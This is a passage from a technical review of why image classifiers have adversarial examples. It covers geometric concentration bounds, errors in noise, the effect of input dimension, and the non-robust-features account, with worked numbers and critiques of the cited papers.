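Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the error rate on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a bell curve lies. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With one error in 10 million, it is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit.

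One of the architectures squares its hidden units, so the researchers could write down its decision boundary exactly. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it separates the classes perfectly only if the half-length of every axis is between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than half of its axes had the wrong length. The network's output for a random point depends a little on all 500 axes, so the mistakes in their lengths average out. An attacker can move the point towards the few worst axes, where the mistakes no longer average out. When the researchers trained the same network on a constant supply of new points, it got every axis right and had no adversarial examples.

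Adversarial examples are therefore avoidable in this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to avoid them with only a modest number of training points. In high dimensions, two random points are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, about 1.64 if they are on different spheres, and about 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere. If we link every pair of points less than, say, 1.5 apart, the inner points are connected to each other and the outer ones are isolated. A classifier based on these links is almost perfect even under attack, because a small perturbation barely changes the distances.

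The theorem thus shows that if a classifier makes errors, most points must be close to an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves a similar result for strings of n random bits. If a classifier has a fixed error rate, an attacker needs to change at most a number of bits proportional to √n, a share of the string that shrinks as n grows.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues checked whether the same limit could hold for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors from the 1% of digits that lie furthest out in a direction in which digits vary a lot. The average L2 distance to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate.

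They also made a cut in a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The region beyond the cut contained only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance from them was just 0.084. This is the tilted boundary of Tanay and Griffin, which makes few errors but lies very close to the data. For real images, the position of the errors can affect this distance much more than their number does.

### Errors in random noise

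Nobody knows exactly how photographs are distributed, but researchers who add random noise to a photograph choose the noise's distribution, so they can apply an isoperimetric inequality to the noisy copies. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested a link between adversarial examples and errors on visibly noisy images, and Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk pursued it in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), they argued that adversarial examples follow naturally from a classifier's errors on noisy images.

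Suppose we add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a photograph, and the classifier is wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies. The Gaussian version of the inequality guarantees that at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

of the copies lie within an L2 distance r of an error, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

If σ is 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at least half of the copies must have an error within r = 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. The noise is about 24 times as long as this distance. To raise the distance above the benchmark radius of 0.5, the error rate in noise would have to fall below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million.

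This guarantee covers the noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the original photograph. If all the errors lay in a distant shell around the photograph, the nearest error could be as far away as 5.5. If the boundary is flat, the photograph is exactly 0.23 from it. A flat boundary is the more realistic case, because the flat-boundary formula agreed well with the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured in real networks.

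If the boundary is flat, we can also calculate the error rate in noise from the distance to the boundary, which shows that a test with noise can miss adversarial examples. The two-layer MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues had adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of about 1.6 to 1.8 but made no errors in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A flat boundary at a distance of 1.6 is 16 standard deviations away, so this noise would practically never cross it. The same boundary can therefore produce both errors in noise and adversarial examples, but this does not explain why training puts the boundary there.

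### A limit for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for a limit that also covers classifiers with no ordinary errors. They treated images as points in an n-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each colour value, which lies between 0 and 1. U is the peak density of a class relative to an even spread over the whole cube, so a class spread evenly over half the cube has U = 2.

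Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. This includes every class except possibly one. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof has three steps:

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube.
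2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, all but a share exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume lies within ε of these points. Only the remaining volume is safe.
3. The density of the class is at most U everywhere, so the safe volume contains at most U times that share of its images.

The theorem as printed has 2π instead of π in the exponent, but the proof supports only π.

At ε = 0.5, the exponential is about 0.456, and dividing it by 2π × 0.5 gives 0.145. At least 85% of the class is therefore misclassified or vulnerable when U = 1, and at least 71% when U = 2. Once U exceeds about 6.9, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

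When U = 1, the class covers the whole cube evenly, and the classifier assigns it at most half. At least half of its images are therefore misclassified without any perturbation, which makes this case less impressive. A classifier can be accurate only on a more compact class. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter formula for a class to which the classifier assigns only a small part of the cube. If the class fills a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U = 10, at least 94% of its images are misclassified or vulnerable at an L2 radius of 0.5. In that case, the formula stays informative until U reaches about 178.

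The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity. The simple formula is the same for both norms, and at 8/255 it gives no guarantee even when U = 1. The tighter formula guarantees about 13% for the class that fills a tenth of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly reach the simple formula's limit in L-infinity, so a better proof would not strengthen the guarantee much.

For photographs, the main problem is the size of U. Suppose the images of a class evenly fill 99% of the range of every colour value. In 3,072 dimensions they occupy 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is about 2.5 × 10¹³, and the simple formula gives no information until ε is about 3. Real photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. If they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite.

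Shafahi and colleagues discussed this possibility themselves. They called the question in their title ill-posed because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They still suspected that the limits for complex images are worse than intuition suggests.

### Classes in a tiny part of the space

People recognise photographs despite small perturbations, which is hard to reconcile with a general proof that robust classifiers cannot exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) started from this conflict in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* and asked which distributions permit a robust classifier. Their answer depends on whether most of a class lies in a very small volume. They call such classes concentrated. Later work uses the term "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

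Their first theorem is that localisation is necessary for robustness. If a classifier withstands L2 perturbations of size ε on all but a share δ of the images, then for at least one class, at least a share 1 − δ of the images lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. A safe image must lie at least ε inside the region with its own label, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far inside. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, reducing the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

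The second theorem also requires the regions to be well separated, because two localised classes could lie in the same small region. If each class has at most a fraction δ of its images outside its own region and at most a fraction γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions, there is a classifier that fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of the images under perturbations of size ε. This classifier labels every point within ε of a class's region with that class.

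Pal and colleagues give an example on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point P, measured along the surface, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class increases without bound towards P, so Shafahi's limit gives no information here. A flat cut at a distance of 0.1 from P is still robust. The density is chosen so that the first class's distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, which means a perturbation of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of that class across the cut. Almost all of the second class is near the equator, too far from P to be pushed across.

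These theorems are consistent with the earlier ones, which still hold for classes that are spread out. They do not provide a general way to find the robust classifier or establish that photographs meet the conditions. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 is encouraging, but it covers only the photographs in the dataset.

### The effect of image size

Higher-resolution images have more dimensions, so they might be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued that they are in *Adversarial vulnerability of neural networks increases with input dimension* (2018). Shafahi and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that the Lipschitz constant of an untrained network with random weights becomes large in high dimensions.

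For example, suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of d colour values, with independent random weights of typical size 1/√d. Weights are often set to this size at the start of training because it keeps the output at a similar size for any d. The gradient has an L2 norm of about 1 whatever the image size, but its L1 norm is about 0.8√d, which is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for a 224 × 224 image. By the dual-norm formula, the same L-infinity budget therefore has seven times the effect on the larger image, while the same L2 budget has the same effect on both.

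This calculation assumes random weights, but training changes them. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the margin, which can grow with image size too, as Tanay and Griffin found with their enlarged digits.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a general version of that finding. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. Anyone with a robust classifier for the small digits can use it on the large ones by first averaging each block. Averaging reduces the L2 length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so an attacker needs a perturbation at least b times as long as on the small digits. The best possible robustness per pixel is therefore the same at every size.

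Networks with standard training were still easier to fool on larger digits. With adversarial training, doubling the width of the digits doubled the L2 length of the perturbations the network could withstand, as the theorem predicts. So the extra vulnerability of the standard networks came from their training, not from the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136), but CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool with either type of training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs.

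Copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank high-resolution images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and pictures from ten AI image generators, labeled by generator. For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with two methods that clean up the image before classification.

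They first checked how localised the classes are. For each class, they made at least 30,000 images by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering the originals, then computed the volume V of a box around them aligned with the main directions of variation. They report λ = −ln(V)/n, so a class with a larger λ occupies a smaller share of the cube. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The dishes and the generated pictures showed the same trend.

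A λ of 0.80 in 3,072 dimensions means a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. With a volume that small, the simple formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound until ε reaches about 28, half the length of the cube's diagonal. The altered copies come from only a few hundred originals in some classes, so a real class may well be larger than its box. But it would have to be larger by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the formula to give a useful bound at the usual radii. A small volume does not show that the classes are far apart, and the researchers did not try to show that they are.

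They then attacked the networks with repeated gradient steps and recorded the mean squared error (MSE) between each original image and its altered version, which is the average of the squared changes to the colour values. For each network, they report the MSE at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the images the network originally classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell with every increase in resolution on all three datasets. They concluded that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows.

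The conclusion depends on how perturbation size is measured. The L2 length of a perturbation is √(n × MSE), and n grows from 12,288 at 64 × 64 pixels to 480,000 at 400 × 400, a factor of 39. The L2 length therefore increases unless the MSE falls by more than a factor of 39.

| Task and network | MSE, 64 pixels | MSE, 400 pixels | L2, 64 pixels | L2, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes, ResNet-50, standard training | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.91 |
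| Dishes, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Seeds, most robust network at each size | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Generators, EfficientNet, standard training | 6.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Generators, ResNet-50, standard training | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

At higher resolution, the L2 length rose for six of the eight networks with standard training on the dishes and the generated pictures, so these six became harder to fool in L2. It fell for the other two, both on the generator task.

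The enlarged digits allow a fair comparison between the two measures. If resolution made no difference to robustness per pixel, the MSE would stay the same and the L2 length would grow in proportion to the width, by a factor of 6.25. For the two ResNet-50s on the dishes, the L2 length grew by factors of only 2.2 and 2.7, so these networks did lose robustness per pixel. Shrinking each image before classifying it could avoid much of that loss, but it would also remove fine detail that may help accuracy.

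Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that an attacker can choose which wrong class the network predicts by using a moderately larger perturbation. Against the most robust networks, the average MSE needed to reach a particular class was 2.2 to 3.9 times that needed to reach any wrong class, so the perturbation's L2 length was about 1.5 to 2 times as large. They left open whether the effect of image size comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks.

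### Regions of confident classification

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer another explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class. For CIFAR-10, they included every image to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for the class. They argue that this set spreads in so many directions that almost any image is close to it, so an attacker can make the network classify a dog as a cat with a tiny change to the image.

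To sample the set, they proceeded as follows:

1. They started from an image of pure noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. They computed the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen class and took a step along it.
3. They set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeded 0.9, and kept that image.

They then measured how many directions the samples spread in. The covariance matrix of the samples has 3,072 eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which are the variances along its main directions. The participation ratio is

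(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₃₀₇₂)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₃₀₇₂²).

If four eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 4. If the four are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 169/103, or about 1.6, because one direction accounts for most of the variance.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10, and about 10 for the CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard ResNet-50 exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

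Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared L2 distance from the starting noise to the final sample rose from near zero for the networks with the highest ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These samples came from classes with ratios of about 80 to 310.

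This evidence is correlational. The networks differ in their architecture, training data and training method, and nobody had trained any of them specifically to reduce the ratio. The trend also has exceptions. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly as high as the standard network's, so a network with a high ratio can still be partly robust.

The word "dimension" is also misleading here. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so if an image has a probability of 0.95, every image in some small ball around it has a probability above 0.9. That ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions, so the confident set has full dimension for both robust and standard networks. The set of images that people recognise as a cat also has full dimension, since a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat with very faint noise on every colour value. The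 participation ratio describes the spread of the samples, and the gap between 3,060 and 10 partly reflects the difference between samples that began as noise and ordinary photographs.

The participation ratio depends heavily on the starting noise. A million images of pure noise, without any gradient steps, would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060, because the standard network needs only a tiny change to the noise to become confident. A robust network needs a large change towards the class, which gives the samples common patterns and lowers the ratio. The ratio and the distance moved therefore partly measure the same thing, so some correlation between them is expected. The probability threshold of 0.9 adds to the difference because it is unusually high for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only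 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more.

Salvatore and colleagues checked the effect of the starting point by measuring the distance to the "truck" set from photographs of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise in place of photographs to measure distance, but it does not show that the spread of the samples makes the distance small.

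For the causal step, they offer a simplified model in which the confident set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and it shrinks to zero as d approaches D. The second is the remaining distance if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072.

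A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The L2 budget of 0.5 allows a squared distance of only 0.25, and the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows at most about 3.0. Even with every dimension filled, a typical image in the model is therefore much too far away for either benchmark attack to reach.

A confident set can also have full dimension and still be far from the images of other classes. In Tanay and Griffin's example, where the right half of each image is either black or white, the classifier assigns each class half of a 10,000-dimensional cube, yet the boundary is far from every image. The number of dimensions therefore does not determine how far the images are from the boundary.

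## From 2018: explanations from the features networks learn

Geometry does not explain why training puts a decision boundary so close to the images. Training may put it there because that makes the network more accurate. Photographs may contain faint patterns that predict the class in both training images and new ones, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. People don't rely on these patterns, so an attacker can reverse them without changing what a person sees.

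### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task in which this certainly happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Another d features are weak, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

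Suppose d is 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and η is 3/√3,072, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right label about 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature.

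Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, about 0.108, towards the wrong label. Each feature's mean changes from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look as they would for the other class, and their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart. The small changes add up as they do in any linear score, but this task also shows why a classifier would put weight on all the weak features, since each one makes it slightly more accurate.

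Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task that is wrong on a share e of ordinary examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19e against shifts of 2η. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This limit follows from the 5% of ordinary examples in which the strong feature is wrong and the weak features contradict it. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these examples, because more would push its total error above 1%. An attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one in the 95% of examples in which the strong one is right. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the ordinary ones, so it again follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all examples.

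More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that standard training gives a linear support vector machine over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy if η is at least 4/√d. Adversarial training makes it rely on the strong feature, which brings both accuracies to 95%.

The proof requires classes that overlap once an attacker has perturbed the inputs. Yang and colleagues found no such overlap among CIFAR-10 photographs, so the proof doesn't establish that accuracy and robustness must conflict on real images. It does show how standard training can produce a fragile classifier when a robust one is available. Tsipras and colleagues found similar behavior in linear classifiers on MNIST. Classifiers trained normally on only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label were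 robust, and adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a claim about photographs. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ:

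useful: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

robustly useful: E[min_{δ∈Δ} y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the example above, the attack lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.90 to about 0.79 and a weak feature's from 0.054 to −0.054. Both kinds of feature help reduce the training loss because of their correlation on unaltered images, so standard training does not favor a feature for being robust.

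Their theoretical model has two bell-shaped classes with opposite means. The most accurate classifier gives each direction a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, so a direction in which the data hardly vary can get a very large weight. For example, the class means might be ±1 horizontally, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.01 vertically, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The horizontal position alone predicts the class correctly 84% of the time, and the vertical position alone does so almost always. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 2,500, which puts its boundary only about 0.01 from the centre of each class.

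This is a tilted boundary like the one Tanay and Griffin described, but here the tilt raises accuracy from 84% to almost 100%. Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against L2 perturbations makes the classifier act as if the data varied more along the narrow directions than it does. If the classifier used a vertical variance of 0.01, the vertical weight would fall from 2,500 to 1, and the centres would be about 0.7 from the boundary.

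### Training images without the fragile features

To test the idea on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. Nobody can list these features, so they used a ResNet-50 as a filter. They had adversarially trained it against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, and assumed that the activations in its last hidden layer contain mainly robust features.

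For each training image x, they picked another training image at random as a starting point. They then changed its colour values over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x:

minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r,

where g(x) stands for the activations. The new image x_r got the label of x. The starting image had nothing to do with that label, so any feature that the robust network ignored should no longer predict it. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way with the activations of a normally trained network. They also repeated both procedures with random noise as the starting point.

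They then trained new networks on these images with standard training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust network's features, from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
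| Standard, robust network's features, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, standard network's features, from photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, standard network's features, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the changed images thus produced partly robust networks. Longer PGD attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, and attacks with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The results also held when the new networks had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not simply encode the filter's weights.

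The new networks were still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At a radius of 0.25, they correctly classified 77% of their training images under attack, 62% of new images made in the same way, and 48% of ordinary test photographs. So some of the robustness did not carry over to new images, and some was lost because the artificial images differ from photographs.

### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

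If non-robust features really predict the class, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by making a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 normally on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they always took the next class in the dataset's list, so that cats became deer.
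3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
4. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class.

The dataset now contained photographs of cats labelled "deer", and only the perturbation connected each image with its label. A new network was trained on these images in the standard way, then tested on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. In the "next class" version, every training photograph had an incorrect label.

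| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs and fish, and the L2 budget for it was 3. Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset.

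The "next class" version is the stricter test. A network could fit those training images by learning to label each shape with the next class, so that anything shaped like a cat is called "deer". It would then get almost every test photograph wrong. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test photographs and the next class for 16.2%.

The result reversed when the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of the test photographs and the next class for 65.5%. Perturbations of this size rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they added little information about the target class. The new network therefore learned from the visible objects.

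These results are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations exploit only accidents of a particular training run or a decision boundary tilted by overfitting. The new networks learned to recognise real photographs from patterns that had fooled another network. They also reached accuracies of 55% (random version) and 44% ("next class" version) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

### Transfer through shared features

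The features account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when the two were trained on different images. If both learned the same fragile pattern, reversing it changes both predictions. For example, in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, every accurate classifier relies on the weak features, so the same shift fools them all.

Ilyas and colleagues used the "next class" images to test this on photographs. They trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on the ordinary test set. They also trained the same architectures on normal data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were fooled more often. The pattern held when they counted only cases in which the fooled network predicted the intended wrong class.

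This correlation covers only five architectures and doesn't prove a cause. But both measurements fit the same explanation, that architectures which readily learn the ResNet-50's fragile features are better at using them and easier to attack through them.

### Objections in the 2019 Distill discussion

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to these experiments in 2019. Gabriel Goh asked whether the perturbations had leaked some robust information about the target class. He found that a network could get a little test accuracy from such leakage in the version with random targets. Leakage can't explain the "next class" result, where the robust features point strongly to the wrong label.

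Goh also pointed out that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature can include the sum of a useful, robust feature and a fragile one that carries no information about the class, because an attacker could reverse the sum by changing only the fragile part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that a network couldn't learn to classify photographs from perturbations of a meaningless part. Their second experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition requires.

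Preetum Nakkiran's reply did more damage to the broadest version of the claim. He constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and found that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment and the original one in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their attack makes the target network predict the wrong class while keeping the average output of a group of similar networks on the correct class.

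Networks trained on ordinary perturbed images reached a test accuracy of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the "next class" version. Networks trained on images with perturbations that fooled only one network reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. These adversarial examples were also much less stable. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86% of them returned to the correct class, while 95% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class.

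Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes. They replied to Nakkiran that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use. That is a reasonable defence of their main claim, but the "not bugs" in their title is too strong, because some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network.

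### How common are the two kinds?

To estimate how often attacks exploit such quirks, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They scored each adversarial example by how much it changes the copies' average output. The score is 1 if the change is as large as the one from replacing the photograph with one of the wrong class. They call examples with scores close to 0, which barely change the copies' output, adversarial bugs. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10. The attacks used 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class.

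| Network | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard training | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the benchmark radius of 8/255, almost all successful attacks on the standard network also changed the outputs of its copies. But PGD keeps raising the loss after the image has changed class, using more of the budget when more is available. An image that already had a bug within 3/255 can therefore end up with a perturbation at 8/255 that also changes the other networks' outputs. The table covers only the examples PGD finds, not every weakness within the ball.

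Crawford and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the attacked network, using gradients only from the copies. For the standard network, the perturbations averaged 0.38 in L2 norm and 0.013, or about 3.3/255, in L-infinity norm. Both averages are below the benchmark radii of 0.5 and 8/255, so removing the quirks of individual networks would still leave many images vulnerable. For the adversarially trained network, the averages were 1.61 and 0.051.

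Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, affected the two weaknesses differently. At 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low scores from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not change the size of the smallest perturbation that worked through the copies. This supports treating bugs and shared features as separate weaknesses, although Crawford and colleagues expect many examples to fall between the two.

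The score assumes that whatever the copies share comes from the data. But the copies also share an architecture and a training method, so the score would also count a weakness caused by either of these as a feature.

### Doubts about robust datasets and other learning methods

Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features, though useful in ordinary training with labels, carried over poorly to methods that learn from images without labels. One such method is contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. This limits the claim that non-robust features are as genuine as any others, since their usefulness seems to depend on how a network learns, but it doesn't make classifiers trained with labels any safer.

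They also questioned the first experiment, because networks trained on the filtered images are far less robust than adversarially trained ones. Crawford and colleagues measured the same gap under L-infinity perturbations. Their network trained on filtered images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues took such a gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust.

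Crawford and colleagues disagree. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on their network scored below 0.10, so bugs do not explain most of its failures. When they used this network as a new filter, the images it produced resembled those from a standard network. They concluded that the network was again using non-robust features, because a robust feature such as the shape of an ear may consist of many smaller patterns that are fragile on their own. Standard training can learn to recognise the ear from these patterns.

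If this is right, changing the images can't fully determine which features a network uses. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports their view that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset, but the way a network computes a feature also matters.

### Superposition

A separate explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Interpretability researchers often describe a feature as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with n activations has only n directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need many more features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks fit in more features by letting the directions overlap, which they called superposition. This works well as long as the features are sparse, meaning each input contains only a few of them.

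Suppose the activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The network reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ).

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers those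 two features at half their strength.

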